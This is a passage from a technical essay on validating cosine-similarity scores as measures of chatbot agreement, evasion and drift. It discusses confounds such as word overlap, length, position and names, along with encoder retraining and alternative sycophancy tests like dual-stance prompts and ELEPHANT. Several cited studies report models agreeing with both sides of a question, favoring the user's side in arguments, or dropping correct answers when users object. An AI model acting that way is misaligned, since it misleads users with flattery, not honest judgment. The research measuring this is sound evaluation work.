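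A good result for one model does not guarantee a fair comparison between models. Suppose the invented scores in each cell are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03. Within either model, a randomly chosen agreeing reply would then outscore a randomly chosen disagreeing one 72 percent of the time, which is an AUC of 0.72. That is not far below the 0.77 to 0.79 in the studies of evasive executives and politicians, and an evaluator might reasonably accept it. Yet the same score ranks the two models in the wrong order. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of replies from both, the AUC drops to 0.56.

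The sample should therefore include every model in the comparison. Computing the AUC separately for replies with similar overlap is also worthwhile. In the example, it would be 0.83 whether the replies all echo or all reword, so the score contains useful information that differences in echoing obscure. With 100 agreeing and 100 disagreeing replies, an AUC around 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so a few hundred labels are enough to detect a serious problem.

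Votes that record the behavior of interest can replace annotators, but Blair and colleagues would have missed the failures they found with hard triplets if they had used votes alone.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Convergent evidence is a strong correlation between the score and other measures of the same behavior, preferably ones that work differently. For example, a cosine meant to measure agreement should correlate strongly with human stance labels and with a stance classifier. Discriminant evidence is a weak correlation between the score and measures of things it is not supposed to capture, so the same cosine should correlate much less with Jaccard similarity, reply length or topic match.

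Agreement between similar encoders is weak evidence that a score measures more than word overlap. This applies to the three encoders that ranked models alike on the PBSS drift score. Human labels and the results of running code are better evidence because they don't depend on embeddings.

Evaluators report discriminant evidence less often, but it may well be more informative here. For example, in the long conversations between language models, embedding distance closely followed Claude Opus 5's ratings of meaning, but it followed the ratings of topic just as closely.

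Agreement and word overlap may also be correlated in reality. If models tend to repeat the words of users they agree with, even a perfect measure of agreement will correlate with overlap. The evaluator then needs to know whether the score still tracks agreement when overlap is held constant.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates this. Imagine predicting the score from overlap with a straight line, predicting agreement from overlap in the same way, and correlating the two sets of prediction errors. The result is the association between score and agreement that overlap does not linearly explain. With s for the score, a for agreement and o for overlap, it is

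r(s, a | o) = (r_sa − r_so · r_ao) / √((1 − r_so²)(1 − r_ao²))

Suppose the score correlates at 0.30 with agreement and at 0.70 with overlap, while agreement and overlap correlate at 0.40. Then

r(s, a | o) = (0.30 − 0.70 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.16)) = 0.02 / 0.65 ≈ 0.03

Overlap alone would have produced a correlation of 0.28, almost all of the original 0.30. With 200 replies, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.14. A weak association could still exist, but the evaluator has no evidence for it.

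A result can survive adjusting for wording. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether psychological questionnaire scales that go together in people's answers also go together in a language model's. A match could arise because related scales use similar words, so the researchers measured how similar the questions' wording was and held it constant, once using each model's own word vectors and once using a separate sentence encoder. Across 14 models, the correlation with the human pattern fell by an average of only 0.002 and 0.008, respectively, so similar wording, as these two methods measured it, did not explain the match. The researchers add that the models could still have learned broader associations between psychological concepts, which this control doesn't address.

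### When the adjustment misleads

Holding overlap constant makes sense only if overlap isn't part of the behavior being measured. A model may repeat the user's claim because it agrees, as in "Yes, the new tax will hurt small firms", and it is hard to answer a question about a tax without mentioning the tax. If a model restated claims whenever it agreed and never otherwise, overlap and agreement would be almost perfectly correlated. Controlling for overlap would then remove nearly all the variation in agreement, and a score that tracked agreement well would appear uninformative.

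The questionnaire study shows how hard it can be to separate word overlap from topic. Surface features alone reproduced 83 percent of the contrast between topics, but 63 percent remained when Feng and colleagues removed the influence of those features from the embedding similarities. The shares add up to 146 percent because they overlap. Questions on one topic share words because they are about the same thing, so a regression can't fully separate the effect of the words from the effect of the topic.

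Rewording the texts avoids some of this difficulty. Feng and colleagues had a language model write 30 paraphrases of each question without the questionnaire's stock phrases, then averaged the paraphrases' embeddings. The contrast kept 84 percent of its original size overall, but this ranged from 24 to 135 percent for individual topics. An average can therefore hide a few topics that depend heavily on wording. In a chatbot evaluation, one could paraphrase each reply while keeping its stance, and check whether the gap between agreeing and disagreeing replies remains.

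The measure of overlap may also be too narrow. Under Jaccard similarity, "hurt" and "harm" count as unrelated words, as do "firm" and "firms" unless the evaluator stems them. "The levy won't harm little businesses" shares almost no words with the user's claim about the tax, yet an encoder may place the two close together because every part of one has a near-synonym in the other. Adjusting for Jaccard similarity would not remove that closeness from the score, and the evaluator might mistake it for a response to stance. Including stems, character sequences and TF-IDF similarity helps with related word forms, but not with true synonyms.

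Random error in the overlap measure causes another problem, which Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) studied in psychology in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. Psychologists often claim that a test predicts something "over and above" a related trait because the test stays significant in a regression that includes the trait. If the measure of the trait is noisy, the regression removes only part of the trait's influence, and the rest appears to be an effect of the test. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positive rates were highest when samples were large and the measures moderately reliable, approaching 100 percent in some cases.

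A larger sample makes this worse. Suppose true overlap, including synonyms, correlates at 0.80 with the score and at 0.50 with agreement, and that the score has no other connection with agreement. The score and agreement then correlate at 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, and controlling for a perfect measure of overlap would reduce this to 0. Now suppose 70 percent of the variance in the measure reflects true overlap and the rest is noise. Its correlations with the score and with agreement shrink to 0.67 and 0.42, and the partial correlation is about 0.18. This would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance with 100 replies but easily meet it with 1,000, although the true value is 0.

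Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the noise in each measure and account for it. These models need either several measures of overlap or a good estimate of reliability. For most evaluators the two-by-two set is simpler, because it controls the wording in advance instead of trying to remove its influence afterwards.

Linear adjustment can also fail to improve a score even when the nuisance variable clearly affects it. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's vectors for single words in context with human judgments. For the most frequent words, people judged that 54 percent of the pairs had the same meaning, while a cosine threshold classified 25 percent that way. Yet adding word frequency to a regression that predicted human ratings on a second dataset raised the explained variance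 only from 44.3 to 44.6 percent.

### Length

Word overlap is not the only thing besides behavior that can change the cosine. Jina AI, a company that makes encoders, measured the effect of length with its own jina-embeddings-v3 and a collection of 1,460 documents. It compared every document with every other, then did the same with single sentences and with blocks of ten documents joined together:

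| Texts compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Single sentences (about 28 words) | 0.254 |
| Documents (about 119 words) | 0.343 |
| Ten documents joined together | 0.658 |

Most of these pairs have little to do with each other, yet their average similarity more than doubles from sentences to joined documents. A threshold of 0.5 would reject most pairs of single documents and accept nearly all pairs of joined ones. Jina AI's explanation is that longer texts contain more ideas, so their embeddings represent a wider range of meaning and are closer to other embeddings on average. Averaging embeddings has a similar effect, as with the posts on Moltbook. If the embedding of ten joined documents were the average of their ten embeddings, the expected cosine would be even higher, about 0.84.

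Extra text can also lower a score by diluting the sentence that answers a question. Both effects shrink the score gap between related and unrelated texts, which evaluators rely on. A model with long replies may therefore get a different score from one with short replies, even if the two behave identically. The simplest control is to compare replies of similar length. Truncating long replies is riskier because it may remove the sentence that takes a position.

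### Position

A sentence's position in a text affects how much it contributes to the embedding. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared each altered version with the original. In the most sensitive group of encoders, an insertion about a fifth as long as the document gave an average cosine similarity of 0.819 when placed at the beginning and 0.968 when placed at the end. In the least sensitive group, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999.

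Writers often put important material first, so an encoder might weight openings more heavily because of their content rather than their position. Lee and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences and estimated how much each contributed to the document's embedding. Earlier sentences still contributed more, though the correlation between position and contribution was weak (−0.08 to −0.13). They suspect that this comes from training, because developers usually cut off the ends of long texts, so encoders are trained on more beginnings than ends.

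This could add to the effect of echoing. Chatbots tend to restate a question at the start of a reply, where the repeated words count most, and may give their answer only at the end. To test for this, an evaluator can move the sentence that gives the answer from the end to the beginning. The score should stay the same, because the behavior has not changed.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* combined several of these effects in one test, which compared two texts for each of 250 factual questions. One text named the subject of the question twice and then added a sentence about the subject that did not contain the answer. The other gave the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Eight retrieval models scored the text with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 8.0 percent of cases. The test is deliberately harsh, since few real replies bury an answer in irrelevant material. But a short evasive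 reply that repeats the subject of the question has the same advantages over a long reply that eventually answers the question.

### Names

Names affect embeddings more than their importance to the content justifies. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) made 20 versions of each of a set of film plot summaries by randomly replacing the names of people and countries. A typical summary had about 117 words, eight of them names. The versions told the same story, but their average cosine similarity was 0.71 with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.77 with all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.78 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

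They also give an example in which a man called Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In one variation, Jelani does the same. In another, Alejandro hunts the bird and eats it. Of 19 encoders, 18 placed the original closer to the version in which Alejandro eats the bird. Unlike the film summaries, this example doesn't isolate the effect of names, because the version with Jelani also replaces many other words ("tenderly inspected the wounded bird"), while the version with the opposite plot keeps more of the original wording.

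In a chatbot evaluation, a reply may get a higher similarity score just because it repeats the user's name, employer or city. Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend removing names from both texts before embedding them. This is sensible when the names are incidental, but not when they carry the answer. If the question is who wrote a book, removing the names takes out the behavior the evaluator wants to measure.

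### High scores for unrelated texts

Some encoders give nearly every pair of texts a high cosine. In the story about the bird, all the scores from the e5 and gte encoders were between 0.90 and 0.98, whether the plot was the same or the opposite. For film summaries with changed names, gte-base gave 0.95, e5-base-v2 gave 0.92, and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 gave 0.71. Part of the gap between the first two and all-MiniLM-L6-v2 may reflect their higher starting point rather than a lower sensitivity to names.

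The rescaling that Chiang and colleagues used for HEROS corrects for this. Suppose random pairs have an average cosine of 0.75 in one encoder and 0.05 in another. A cosine of 0.95 in the first then becomes (0.95 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.80, and a cosine of 0.71 in the second becomes about 0.69. The gap between them shrinks from 0.24 to 0.11.

Jina AI's measurements show that the random pairs also need to match the texts under study in length. An evaluator who applied the single-sentence baseline (0.254) to very long replies could mistake an ordinary score of 0.658 for strong similarity. Subtracting the same baseline from every score doesn't change their ranking, so it can't fix an encoder that places opposite claims close together. It does make scores from different encoders easier to compare, and it shows how little of the range from 0 to 1 some encoders use.

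## Can the encoder be repaired?

Retraining can make an encoder much better at recognizing a reversed claim, but wording still causes many of its errors. In the deliberation data, retraining raised the best encoder's accuracy from 48 to 80 percent on hard triplets, but only from 65 to 69 percent on people's real statements. A small projection fitted to votes on one topic does better, but it needs new votes for every topic. Telling an encoder which side to look for and re-sorting its results with a second model have both helped little. This evidence comes from standalone statements and arguments, not from chatbot replies.

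### Training on misleading wording

Since ordinary contrastive training seldom tests stance, Blair and colleagues trained encoders on triplets in which the wording points to the wrong text.

They started with 2,000 political and social issues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each, from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then rewrote a sample of these opinions, following the same instructions that produced the hard triplets for testing. The instructions give the example "Renewable energy must be prioritized above all else". The reversal says it "should NOT be prioritized above all else", and the match calls dependence on fossil fuels the greatest threat and demands action on clean power.

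For an anchor a, a match p and a reversal n, training lowers the loss

L = log(1 + exp(−[cos(a, p) − cos(a, n)]))

The loss falls as the match moves closer to the anchor than the reversal is. Training sentence-T5-XL used 750 triplets and took less than 20 minutes on one GPU.

### Why the training works

The cosine margin between the two texts is the sum of a stance part Δ_S and a nuisance part Δ_T, which holds wording and style. To explain the effect of training, Blair and colleagues give the nuisance part an adjustable weight λ. In the simplest case, the margin becomes Δ_S + λΔ_T. Ordinary cosine has λ = 1, and a score that ignores wording has λ = 0. The average loss over all triplets, called the risk, is

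R(λ) = E[log(1 + exp(−Δ_S − λΔ_T))]

The theorem's only condition is that the average Δ_T among triplets with the same stance parts is never positive and is sometimes negative, meaning that wording on average favors the reversal. If this holds, R(λ) is lower than R(1) whenever 0 ≤ λ < 1.

The proof looks at the slope of the risk:

R′(λ) = E[−Δ_T / (1 + exp(Δ_S + λΔ_T))]

At λ = 0, the denominator depends only on stance, so one can first average Δ_T over triplets with the same stance parts. That average is zero or negative, and the minus sign in front makes the slope positive. The risk is also convex in λ, so its slope never decreases as λ grows. The slope is therefore positive from 0 to 1, and any reduction of λ within that range lowers the risk.

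A positive slope at zero also means the risk keeps falling as λ goes below zero. Suppose stance adds 0.03 to every margin and wording subtracts 0.10λ. The loss is 0.729 at λ = 1, 0.678 at λ = 0 and 0.630 at λ = −1. An encoder with a negative λ would penalize a reply for repeating the user's words, even if the reply agreed with the user. Blair and colleagues stop training early to avoid this.

By the same calculation, another remedy is to balance the training triplets so that, whatever the stances, wording favors the match in half of them and the reversal equally strongly in the other half. The average Δ_T would then be zero, and so would the slope of the risk at λ = 0. Because the risk is convex, it would be lowest there. Such a training set would reward the encoder for ignoring wording rather than for reversing its effect.

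The theorem doesn't guarantee success on real statements, because it concerns data in which wording misleads. It also describes one weight on a fixed embedding, whereas training changes the encoder itself.

### What the tuned encoders gained

| Encoder | Natural triplets, before → after (%) | Hard triplets, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 → 68.6 | 48.3 → 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 → 63.0 | 26.7 → 78.7 |
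| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 → 61.1 | 6.3 → 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 → 58.6 | 8.2 → 27.4 |

After training, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 still place the reversal closer to the anchor in most hard triplets. The other two encoders improve substantially, but GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test triplets from the same instructions, so the encoders may have learned some patterns specific to its rewrites. The natural triplets are a fairer test because people wrote the anchors and cast the votes.

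The gains there are modest. Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy rose on eight of the 11 datasets and fell on the other three. The tuned encoder predicted preferences better for 52 percent of the 442 participants in the test data and worse for 31 percent.

About half of the gain in natural accuracy doesn't depend on misleading wording. Blair and colleagues also trained on triplets in which the match kept the anchor's words and the opposing text used different ones, as often happens in ordinary writing. This raised natural accuracy to 67.0 percent and hard accuracy to 59.3 percent. Training on opinions therefore helps by itself, but most of the improvement on hard triplets comes from the conflict between wording and stance.

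The tuned cosines also followed the strength of people's agreement more closely. Rank correlations with the 0-to-6 ratings rose from 0.44 and 0.42 to 0.61 and 0.54 for the two abortion surveys, and from 0.25 to 0.39 for the chatbot survey.

Wording still causes errors after tuning. GPT-4o sorted 913 of the tuned encoder's errors by likely cause and attributed 61 percent to surface similarity. In another 20 percent, the participant had written too little to reveal a preference, a problem no encoder could correct.

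### Negation and hedging

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* uses a different kind of training triplet, made up of a sentence, a hedged version of it, and a negation. GPT-3.5 wrote four negations and two hedged versions of each of 31,000 sentences. For a sentence about a plane in flight, one negation uses the phrase "is grounded", and one hedged version uses "reportedly flying". Training pulls the hedged version toward the original and pushes the negation away. The retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 is called HedgeMPNet.

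In the researchers' example, the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine between the first sentence and one saying there is no doubt that global warming is real rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The average score on four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2.

HedgeMPNet's performance dropped mostly in search. Its average over the 56 datasets of the general benchmark MTEB fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its average for search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8. An encoder that moves opposing claims apart may miss matches that a search by subject should find.

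HedgeMPNet has two further weaknesses for evaluating chatbots. The hedged and negated sentences in its training data keep most of the original words, so training does little to teach the model to recognize agreement expressed in different words. Training also treats a hedged claim as nearly the same as the original. The hedging phrases include "not sure" and "unclear", which could pull "It is unclear if the new tax will hurt small firms" toward "The new tax will hurt small firms". That would be a serious fault in a measure of evasion, or of drift from a firm answer to a doubtful one.

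### Finding stance in a frozen encoder

A projection leaves the encoder unchanged and keeps only a few combinations of its coordinates. Blair and colleagues learned a separate projection for each of their 11 datasets. If ψ(a) is the embedding of a participant's text and ψ(x) that of a statement, the score is

score(a, x) = −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²

The matrix Lᵀ turns each embedding into 20 numbers. Training adjusts L so that statements a participant preferred end up closer to that participant's own text.

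With sentence-T5-XL, the projections were correct on 77.6 percent of natural triplets and 81.1 percent of hard ones, although their training included no hard triplets. The unchanged encoder's embeddings must therefore contain much information about stance that their cosine similarity reflects poorly. In the example about religion and politics, the tuned encoder gave the reversal a similarity of 0.79 and the match 0.81. After projection, the similarities were −0.74 and 0.99.

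Even a single direction reached 70.1 percent on natural triplets, more than the tuned encoder, and 74.0 percent on hard ones. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 directions.

The main difficulty is getting labels, because the projection needs texts by people who have also voted on other statements about the same topic. On average, it outperformed the tuned encoder with about 50 labeled triplets and stopped improving at about 1,000. Someone who approved of five statements and rejected five others supplies 25 triplets for each text they wrote, so 50 triplets don't require many votes. But triplets from only one or two people may generalize poorly to other people.

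For a chatbot, the anchor would be the user's prompt, and annotators would mark which replies agreed with it. This is practical for a fixed set of topics, such as ten political questions put to every model, but much less so for ordinary conversations, which can be about anything.

Testing only on held-out natural votes can also hide faults in the projection. When Blair and colleagues fitted the projection to the tuned encoder instead of the original one, natural accuracy hardly changed (78.0 percent), but hard accuracy rose from 81.1 to 87.4 percent. They suspect that the original projections had kept some directions that encode wording, because wording helps predict votes in natural data. Replacing the distance in the score with a dot product also hardly changed natural accuracy (77.9 percent), but it lowered hard accuracy to 73.3 percent.

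Cao proposes a simpler adjustment that reweights the encoder's existing coordinates. It needs triplets of a text, a paraphrase and a negation. For each coordinate k, one computes how much it adds to the paraphrase's lead over the negation in cosine similarity. Averaging this over the triplets and dividing by the largest average gives v_k, and the weight is

w_k = exp(a·v_k) / Σⱼ exp(a·vⱼ)

The constant a controls how much the weights differ. At a = 2, the most helpful coordinate gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that makes no difference.

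Reweighting raised the accuracy of ten encoders on simple negations by an average of 4.5 percentage points and lowered their correlation with human similarity ratings by about one point. On SemAntoNeg, a harder test with antonyms, weights learned from 200 training examples raised the average accuracy of eight general-purpose encoders from 59 to 74 percent. Weights learned from simple negations added only 2.4 points there, so the training examples need to resemble the task. Cao recommends the weights only for tasks that depend on negation and keeps the original embedding for everything else.

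Unlike a projection, reweighting can't combine coordinates. If information about stance is spread across many coordinates that also carry topic or style, making some of them larger will not isolate it.

### Asking for a stance

Some newer encoders accept an instruction along with the text, so the right instruction might repair them without any training. Blair and colleagues tried this with two encoders. For Qwen2-1.5B-instruct, asking for statements with the same stance and values gave 53.8 percent on the natural triplets, the same as an instruction written for web search. For Stella, the stance instruction gave 52.7 percent and a general similarity instruction gave 52.8 percent.

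Sparacino and colleagues studied why encoders respond so weakly to instructions about stance. Their queries joined an instruction, such as "Find evidence refuting", to a claim. They then removed one word w at a time from the query Q and recorded how its cosine with an argument D changed:

Δ_w = cos(Q without w, D) − cos(Q, D)

They summarized these changes in two ways. Relative claim sensitivity is the share of the total absolute change that comes from the words of the claim, and relative instruction sensitivity is the remaining share, which comes from the instruction. Directional impact is the average signed change for stance words such as "refuting". Removing the stance word should raise the cosine if the argument is on the wrong side, giving a positive directional impact, and lower it if the argument is on the requested side, giving a negative one.

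For Qwen3-Embedding-8B without further training, the claim accounted for 75 percent of the changes. The stance word had little effect, with a directional impact of about 0.04 for arguments on the wrong side and −0.01 for those on the right side.

### Topical collapse

Sparacino and colleagues then trained the encoder on triplets, each containing a query, an argument on the requested side of a claim and one on the other side. On held-out claims, wrong-side arguments fell from 39.7 to 2.0 percent of the results. The directional impact grew to 0.24 for wrong-side arguments and −0.20 for right-side ones.

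But on a validation set written by GPT-5, arguments on the requested side of a different claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent of the results. A search for arguments against a new tax might now return an argument against a new airport. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse, meaning that the encoder weights stance words so heavily that it represents the topic less precisely. They attribute it to the training data, in which every deliberately chosen negative was on the right topic.

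They also point out that the claim's share of the word-removal changes fell from 75 to 64 percent. This is weaker evidence than the search results, because the share can fall without any loss of sensitivity to the topic. For example, if removing claim words changes the cosine by a total of 0.060 and removing instruction words changes it by 0.020, the claim's share is 75 percent. If the instruction's total rises to 0.034, the claim's share falls to 64 percent, even though the claim's total is still 0.060.

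To restore topic information, the researchers balanced the negatives. A third took the wrong side of the same claim, a third took the requested side of another claim, and a third took the wrong side of another claim. They also replaced half of the same-claim negatives with rewrites by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Negating an argument can produce a false statement, and an encoder might learn to detect the falsehood. The rewrites therefore accept the argument's facts but deny that they bear on the claim. For example, "Small firms have thin margins, so the tax will hurt them" could become "Small firms have thin margins, but the tax will not hurt them."

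The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's results in each category before training, after the original training and after training with both changes.

| Test set | Correct | Wrong side, same claim | Requested side, other claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 validation set | 62.8 → 84.9 → 85.7 | 28.9 → 1.5 → 2.7 | 5.6 → 12.9 → 11.0 |
| General claims | 62.8 → 82.4 → 84.5 | 33.5 → 3.9 → 6.2 | 2.3 → 11.7 → 7.8 |
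| Fact-checking claims | 53.1 → 65.0 → 67.0 | 33.0 → 3.0 → 4.2 | 9.3 → 29.2 → 26.2 |
| Brain tumor treatments | 66.6 → 63.9 → 69.0 | 19.3 → 3.7 → 3.3 | 12.3 → 32.4 → 27.8 |

The balanced data undid only 15 to 41 percent of the increase in off-topic results. Retraining was still worthwhile on the first three sets, where many more results were correct than before. On the medical set, which has only 14 claims, the original training made the results slightly worse overall.

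Two smaller encoders could not balance topic and stance as well. On the general claims, the original training had reduced the rate of wrong-side results from 41.1 to 17.5 percent for Instructor-XL and from 35.9 to 12.4 percent for BGE-large. With the balanced data and rewrites, the rates rose to 31.4 percent for Instructor-XL and 23.2 percent for BGE-large.

Low error rates on these sets may not carry over to replies that echo a prompt. In the original training data, the arguments for and against a claim had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.09, compared with 0.59 for the rewrites. If the test arguments overlap as little as the original ones, the tests include few opposing texts that repeat the same words.

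### Adding a cross-encoder

A bi-encoder embeds two texts separately, while a cross-encoder processes them together and outputs a score. Search systems often use a cross-encoder as a reranker, which re-sorts the bi-encoder's best results. Processing the texts together should make stance easier to detect, because the model can compare what each text says about the same thing.

Sparacino and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B. It barely helped the original encoder, lowering wrong-side results from 39.7 to 38.5 percent. With the tuned encoder, it raised wrong-side results from 2.0 to 35.3 percent and lowered the share of correct results from 95.0 to 64.5 percent. The reranker sets the final order, so its bias toward topical matches replaced what the encoder had learned.

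This result concerns one reranker's training, not cross-encoders in general. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct read a query together with two documents and chose the more relevant one. On NevIR, a search benchmark about negation, it got 74.0 percent of the items right, compared with 40.6 percent for HedgeMPNet and 25 percent for guessing. Llama is far larger than HedgeMPNet, so reading the texts together may not explain the whole gap.

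### What scoring replies would require

To work on chatbot output, the encoder would need to be retrained on pairs that look like prompts and replies. Retraining still could not help with a reply like "You're right", because the encoder processes the reply without the prompt. A language model could first expand the reply into a full claim, such as "The new tax will hurt small firms", but that model would then have made most of the judgment itself.

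For longer replies, the training data should include agreement and disagreement, each with and without the prompt's wording. If the only examples were disagreement that repeats the prompt's wording and agreement that doesn't, the encoder could learn to penalize repetition. Several chatbots should write the replies, because an encoder trained on one chatbot's replies could learn its stock phrases for agreeing.

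The right repair also depends on the behavior being measured. Training that pushes "yes" and "no" apart would help with agreement, but it could make the encoder worse at detecting evasion if it moved either answer away from the question. Topical collapse would be especially harmful for evasion, since much of what the cosine detects in evasive answers is a change of topic. Separate projections of one frozen encoder might serve both purposes with little compute, each trained on labels for its own behavior instead of on votes.

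Scores would also have to be comparable across prompts, and the rankings used to test these repairs provide little evidence that they are. Cosines of 0.81 for a match and 0.79 for a reversal leave little room for a cut-off that works for every prompt and chatbot. A convincing test would use topics and chatbots absent from the training data and include rebuttals that repeat the user's sentence almost word for word.

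## Which other measures are better validated?

Researchers have compared several measures of agreement and evasion directly with human labels. The most dependable tests of agreement ask the model both sides of a question and require a yes or no. For open-ended replies, LLM judges match human labels fairly well, but they make some of the same mistakes as encoders, such as accepting a reply as an answer because it is on topic. Measures of drift have much weaker human validation, and the safest are checks that a program can run, such as whether an output has the required format.

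### Putting both sides to the model

A model that agrees with a user might have given the same opinion to anyone. An evaluator can check this by repeating the prompt with the user's stance reversed. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) did this on 25 topics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. Each prompt stated the user's view, asked whether the model agreed, and required a YES or NO before any explanation. Buchan tested the two stances in separate conversations and ran repeated trials of each.

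The model agreed 90 percent of the time when the user preferred books to movies and disagreed about as often when the user preferred movies, so it had a stable preference for books. The first result alone would have looked like sycophancy. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever side the user took.

Buchan measures the degree of sycophancy on a topic by the lower of the two agreement rates:

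degree = min(agreement with side A, agreement with side B)

For books and movies this is roughly 0.1. A model that agreed with cat lovers 95 percent of the time and dog lovers 90 percent of the time would score 0.9. On seven of the 25 topics, Llama agreed with both sides more than 60 percent of the time, and its average agreement on those topics was 93 percent.

A short program extracted the YES or NO from each reply or, if there was none, a phrase of agreement or disagreement. It matched human judgment on 95 to 96 percent of 100 replies, which is good, though the required format makes the task easy. This check also tests only whether the model agreed, not whether agreeing with both sides is always sycophantic. Llama agreed with both sides of a question about the ethics of zoos (73 and 87 percent), but an intervention that nearly eliminated agreement on the other sycophantic topics had much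 less effect on this one. Buchan suspects that training had given the model a real value on this topic that only resembles sycophancy.

The same intervention shows why attempts to fix a model should be tested on both true and false claims. Buchan changed the model's internal activity to make it agree less. The model already rejected false claims such as "The Earth is flat" more than 94 percent of the time, so a test with only false claims would have shown no harm. But its agreement with the true versions, such as "The Earth is round", fell by 20 percent.

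An evaluator also needs to vary the order of the two positions when both appear in one prompt. In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) described a bet between the user and a friend about a factual question and asked the model to name the winner. They used 100 questions, swapped who held the correct answer and who came first, and ran every prompt 50 times. All four models favored the answer that came last, even when the bet was between two friends and didn't involve the user. The tendency to side with the user was stronger when the user's answer came last. Without the swaps, some of this order effect would have been counted as sycophancy.

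Another measure is how often a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, using objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". For the open model OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12 to 32 percent after a training stage that contrasts preferred replies with rejected ones.

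Since the answers are multiple-choice options, the wording of the reply doesn't affect this score. The score does vary with the wording of the objection, so Blank and colleagues averaged over 11 versions of different strength. Their test measures whether a model changes its answer under pressure, which is narrower than agreement. A model can keep its answers to multiple-choice factual questions and still endorse every political opinion a user expresses.

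### Keyword matching

Longer replies need another way to determine the stance, and searching them for words such as "agree" brings back the word-overlap problem. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas, such as a trauma therapist or a private equity partner, and 4,950 opinions that each ended with a request for agreement. The models had to begin their replies with AGREE (scored 1), PARTIALLY AGREE or PARTIALLY DISAGREE (both 0.5), or DISAGREE (0).

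If a reply did not begin with one of these labels, the program searched the whole reply for the keywords. A reply such as "Many economists agree that the tax will help small firms" could then count as agreement with a user who thinks the tax will hurt them. Shah and colleagues don't report how often the program used this fallback. They refer to an appendix for a comparison with manual labels, but the appendix contains only the matching rules.

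One of their results illustrates the risk. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, had an agreement score of 1.00 with every persona and without any persona. It may agree with everything, but a model this small might also just copy the first label in the instructions, which was AGREE. Changing the order of the labels would distinguish these explanations, but reversing the opinions would not.

Buchan's program also matched phrases when a reply had no clear YES or NO, but it had rules for constructions such as "absolutely not". The more important difference is that Buchan compared the results with human judgment.

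### Counting the arguments on each side

A chatbot can favor the user's view by choosing which arguments to mention, even if it never writes "I agree". *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* measures this in conversations about 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The researchers listed 201 considerations, each favoring one direction of a decision. Claude Sonnet 4 then marked which of them the chatbot raised in each of 10,019 conversations.

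The participants had already indicated which way they were leaning. For the ordinary chatbot, the study's regression gives these chances that it would raise a particular consideration:

| | User leans toward more | User leans toward less |
|---|---|---|
| Consideration favors more | 41.0% | 26.9% |
| Consideration favors less | 24.5% | 39.1% |

The chatbot raised about 40 percent of the considerations that supported the user's leaning and 26 percent of those that opposed it, a gap of 14 percentage points. The study reports 29 points, which is the sum of the gaps in the two rows. On average, 62 percent of the considerations in a conversation favored the user's side.

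The table has the advantage of a paired-stance test because it compares the same considerations under opposite leanings. If one side of a decision has better arguments, those arguments should come up whichever way the user leans. Participants' later messages could still influence the chatbot, so the researchers also analyzed its first replies to 60 fixed opening messages, one for each decision and leaning. The gap in those replies was still about 12 points.

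Claude also rated each conversation from 1 to 9 for how much the chatbot agreed with the user and how much it flattered them. Research assistants answered the same questions about a random subset of conversations, and their answers correlated strongly with all three of Claude's measures. The measures also increased when the researchers instructed the chatbot to make users feel confident in their leaning. The gap in considerations roughly doubled, to 29 points, and the agreement and flattery ratings rose in all 30 tasks.

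The count's main weakness is that it gives every consideration the same weight. A reply that lists three small advantages of the user's plan and one fatal flaw is scored as 75 percent sycophantic, although the user might well drop the plan after reading it. The agreement rating can help, since a judge can take the overall recommendation into account. The count also takes work to set up, because each new topic needs its own list of considerations.

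### ELEPHANT

Personal advice is harder to score, because the user's view is often implicit. Someone who asks how to handle a "difficult" coworker has already decided who is to blame. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, built a test called ELEPHANT for such cases. It covers five behaviors that protect the user's self-image:

- comforting the user without criticism
- judging that the user did nothing wrong
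- using hedged, indirect language
- suggesting only ways of coping instead of actions that would change the situation
- accepting the assumptions in the question

GPT-4o labeled each reply as showing a behavior or not. To check the labels, three annotators independently labeled 150 replies for each behavior, 750 in all. Cheng and colleagues report the agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

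κ = (p_observed − p_chance) / (1 − p_chance)

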